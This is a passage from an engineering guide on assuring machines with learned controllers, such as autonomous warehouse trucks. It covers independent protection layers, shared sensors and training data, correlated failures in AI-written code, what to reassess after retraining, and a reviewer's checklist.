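The process industry has strict rules for such credit. According to the consultancy Primatech, a layer counts as independent only if it still works despite the event that started the trouble, the failure of any part of another credited layer, and the conditions that made another layer fail. In slides from 2016, the UK safety regulator, HSE, says it would not accept credit for an operator as a separate layer if the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* explains that the industry's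 standard, IEC 61511, lets a plant's ordinary control system reduce the calculated risk by a factor of at most ten. These rules do not apply to warehouse trucks, but a maker who claims a factor of a thousand for a learned planner is claiming a hundred times what a chemical plant may claim for its ordinary control system.

#### Shared sensors

Protection layers can share a sensor without harm if the designers credit only one of them. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. After a leak, trained models forecast how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before it becomes flammable. A conventional emergency shutdown acts automatically at the flammability limit, whatever the models forecast. The models and the shutdown can use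 the same hydrogen sensors. Flehmig and colleagues place the models at usage level D of TR 5469, outside the safety function, which is reasonable because the safety argument relies only on the shutdown. If the designers also credited the operators' early response, a sensor stuck at zero would disable both credited layers.

Two layers can also rely on the same map of the surroundings. Suppose a conventional program checks each of the truck's planned movements against the planner's own map. If the learned detector misses a worker, they won't be on the map, and the program will approve a movement towards them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe eight arrangements of AI and guards, and do not regard a guard as assured if it relies on the main system's map. Separate sensors, or a backup that measures distance itself, would give the truck a real second layer.

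*Synergistic Simplex* allows a narrow exception. It proves that a safety layer may use the output of a learned function without weakening its protection against obstacle-detection errors, provided that the learned function and the obstacle detector do not depend on each other. In its example, a car's safety layer takes lane markings from a neural network and brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane. The proof assumes that obstacles stand still and sensors work, and it does not cover simultaneous errors in lane and obstacle detection. In the test car, one network produced both outputs, so low sun could plausibly spoil both at once. A designer therefore still has to estimate how often they fail together.

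#### Shared data and shared authors

Suppose two detectors each miss one person in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters. But if both were trained on images without white overalls, and one person in 2,000 wears them, both could miss everyone wearing them. The pair would then fail once in 2,000 encounters, 500 times as often as with independent errors, even if the detectors used separate cameras and computers.

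ISO 13849-1 awards points for measures against failures that could disable two channels at once. According to Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines*, physical separation of the signal paths earns 15 points and using a different technology or physical principle earns 20. A design needs 65 of the 100 points. The system was written with hardware in mind, so two detectors from different makers could score well even if they were trained on the same images.

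AI-written software has a similar weakness. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 programs that AI coding agents had written from one specification, in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same test case 429 times in a million, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the average would have been below one if failures were independent. In another experiment, reported in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a majority vote of five AI-written programs achieved less than half the improvement that independence would have allowed.

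These experiments concern ordinary programs, not trained controllers, but they also matter for a machine's conventional software. If one AI model writes the truck's speed monitor, its backup and the tests for both, all three may reflect the same misunderstanding. A reviewer should ask who or what wrote each one, and from which specification.

#### A learned layer without safety credit

A learned layer can be worth having even if the safety argument assumes it does nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby take their model from nuclear power, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe conditions, and a conventional shutdown system provides the assurance. On the truck, a learned detector could act as the limitation system by slowing the truck before the scanner has to stop it. If it prevented nine stops in ten, 12 stops an hour would fall to about one, and workers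 would have less reason to mute the scanner.

### What to repeat after retraining

A sound bound holds for every output of the model, as long as its stated assumptions about the machine and the surroundings are true. Retraining the model therefore changes little in the hazard analysis, whereas it affects most of the evidence for a claim about the model's behaviour.

| Item | Hazard with a sound bound | Hazard with a behaviour claim |
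|---|---|---|
| List of outputs | Check for new outputs and connections | The same |
| Demand rate | Measure again and recalculate wear | Measure again how often the machine meets people |
| Separation from the model | Check if computers, network or permissions changed | The same, for any conventional backup |
| Training data | No review needed | Review again |
| Behaviour tests | Not needed | Repeat, or show that the new version is no worse |
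| Monitors for unfamiliar inputs | Not needed | Test and adjust again |

Some parts wear out with use, so their dangerous failure rate depends on the demand rate. Manufacturers give such parts a B10D value, which Lundteigen defines as the number of cycles after which 10% have failed dangerously. The dangerous failure rate is approximately 0.1·n/B10D, where n is the number of operations per hour. A relay with a B10D of 2 million that operates ten times an hour has a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within the range for PL d. If the retrained planner triggers it 100 times an hour, the rate rises to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only PL b.

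Designers can measure the demand rate quickly. If the new planner causes 1,000 demands in 100 hours, and they are independent, the designers know the rate to within about 6%. The same count can warn them that the model is deteriorating. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) recommends monitoring how often a machine makes emergency stops, because a rise suggests that something is wrong.

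#### Why a partial monitor is different

Designers sometimes estimate how often the controller creates a dangerous situation, multiply this by the share of such situations that the monitor misses, and reuse that share after retraining the controller. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed that this can give wrong results. They saved a simulated car's learned controller at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 trips, with and without the same conventional monitor, which could brake before a crash. The table compares two versions of the controller in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

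| | Earlier version | After more training |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Further training improved the controller but made the complete car more dangerous, because it removed many of the situations the monitor could handle and the remaining ones were harder for it. An engineer who reused the monitor's old success rate would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km over all four traffic levels, instead of the actual 0.174.

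Terrosi and colleagues used a crude simulated car that crashed far more often than any real product, so their results show that changing a controller can make its monitor less effective, but not how often this happens. They conclude that engineers must reassess the controller and monitor together after every change. This applies to monitors that miss some dangers, such as a scanner that often misses people in dark clothing. A retrained planner could learn to avoid everyone except the people the scanner misses. A speed monitor that limits every command remains as effective when the commands change.

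#### Reusing evidence about behaviour

Picardi and colleagues explain that even a small change in the training data can have unpredictable effects, so current practice would require a full reassessment and a new safety case (the structured argument that the system is safe enough). With AMLAS, the developers would have to repeat all six stages. Picardi and colleagues propose reassessing only the parts that a change affects, just as developers sometimes retrain only some layers of a network.

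The proposal is still incomplete. The follow-up by Vardal (2024) covers only the first stage, mainly the monitors that detect a change. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, from October 2026, lists rules for carrying evidence forward as an unsolved problem. Until such rules exist, a maker can collect the evidence that *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends for updated systems: comparisons with the previous version, repeated tests, safety indicators collected in service, and records of who approved each release. A maker should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

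### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can start with the hazards that would cause the worst injuries and ask the maker for the documents in the table.

| Question | Documents |
|---|---|
| Which hazards depend on a bound, and which on the model's behaviour? | Hazard table with the chosen approach and the reason for each hazard |
| What happens if the model sends its worst command now? | Record of a test with a script in place of the model |
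| What does each limit assume about brakes, loads, floors and people? | Calculations, brake tests and site inspections |
| Is the safe state safe everywhere, including on a ramp or in front of a fire exit? | Stopping tests and a site plan with restricted areas |
| What do the credited layers share? | Wiring and power diagrams, list of training data, and record of who or what wrote the software |
| How rare must the model's errors be, and how many independent tests support that? | Test report with conditions, failures and model version |
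| How often does the limit act, and who has switched it off? | Demand log and bypass log |
| What has changed since the tests? | Version history, comparison with the previous version and release approval |

For every assumption that can change in service, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording the signal that monitors it, the value at which it no longer holds, the response and its deadline, and the person responsible. For the truck's brakes, an entry might read: "Measured deceleration at each stop; below 1.6 m/s²; reduce top speed before the next trip; shift supervisor". A reviewer who finds only "brakes in good condition" should ask for the missing details.

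The test report should also count safe completions separately from all completions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* uses the term "unsafe success" for a robot that finishes its task by breaking a safety rule. If the truck delivers 990 of 1,000 pallets but passes too close to a worker on 30 of those trips, its success rate is 99% but its safe success rate is 96%. The reviewer should ask to see the records of those 30 trips.
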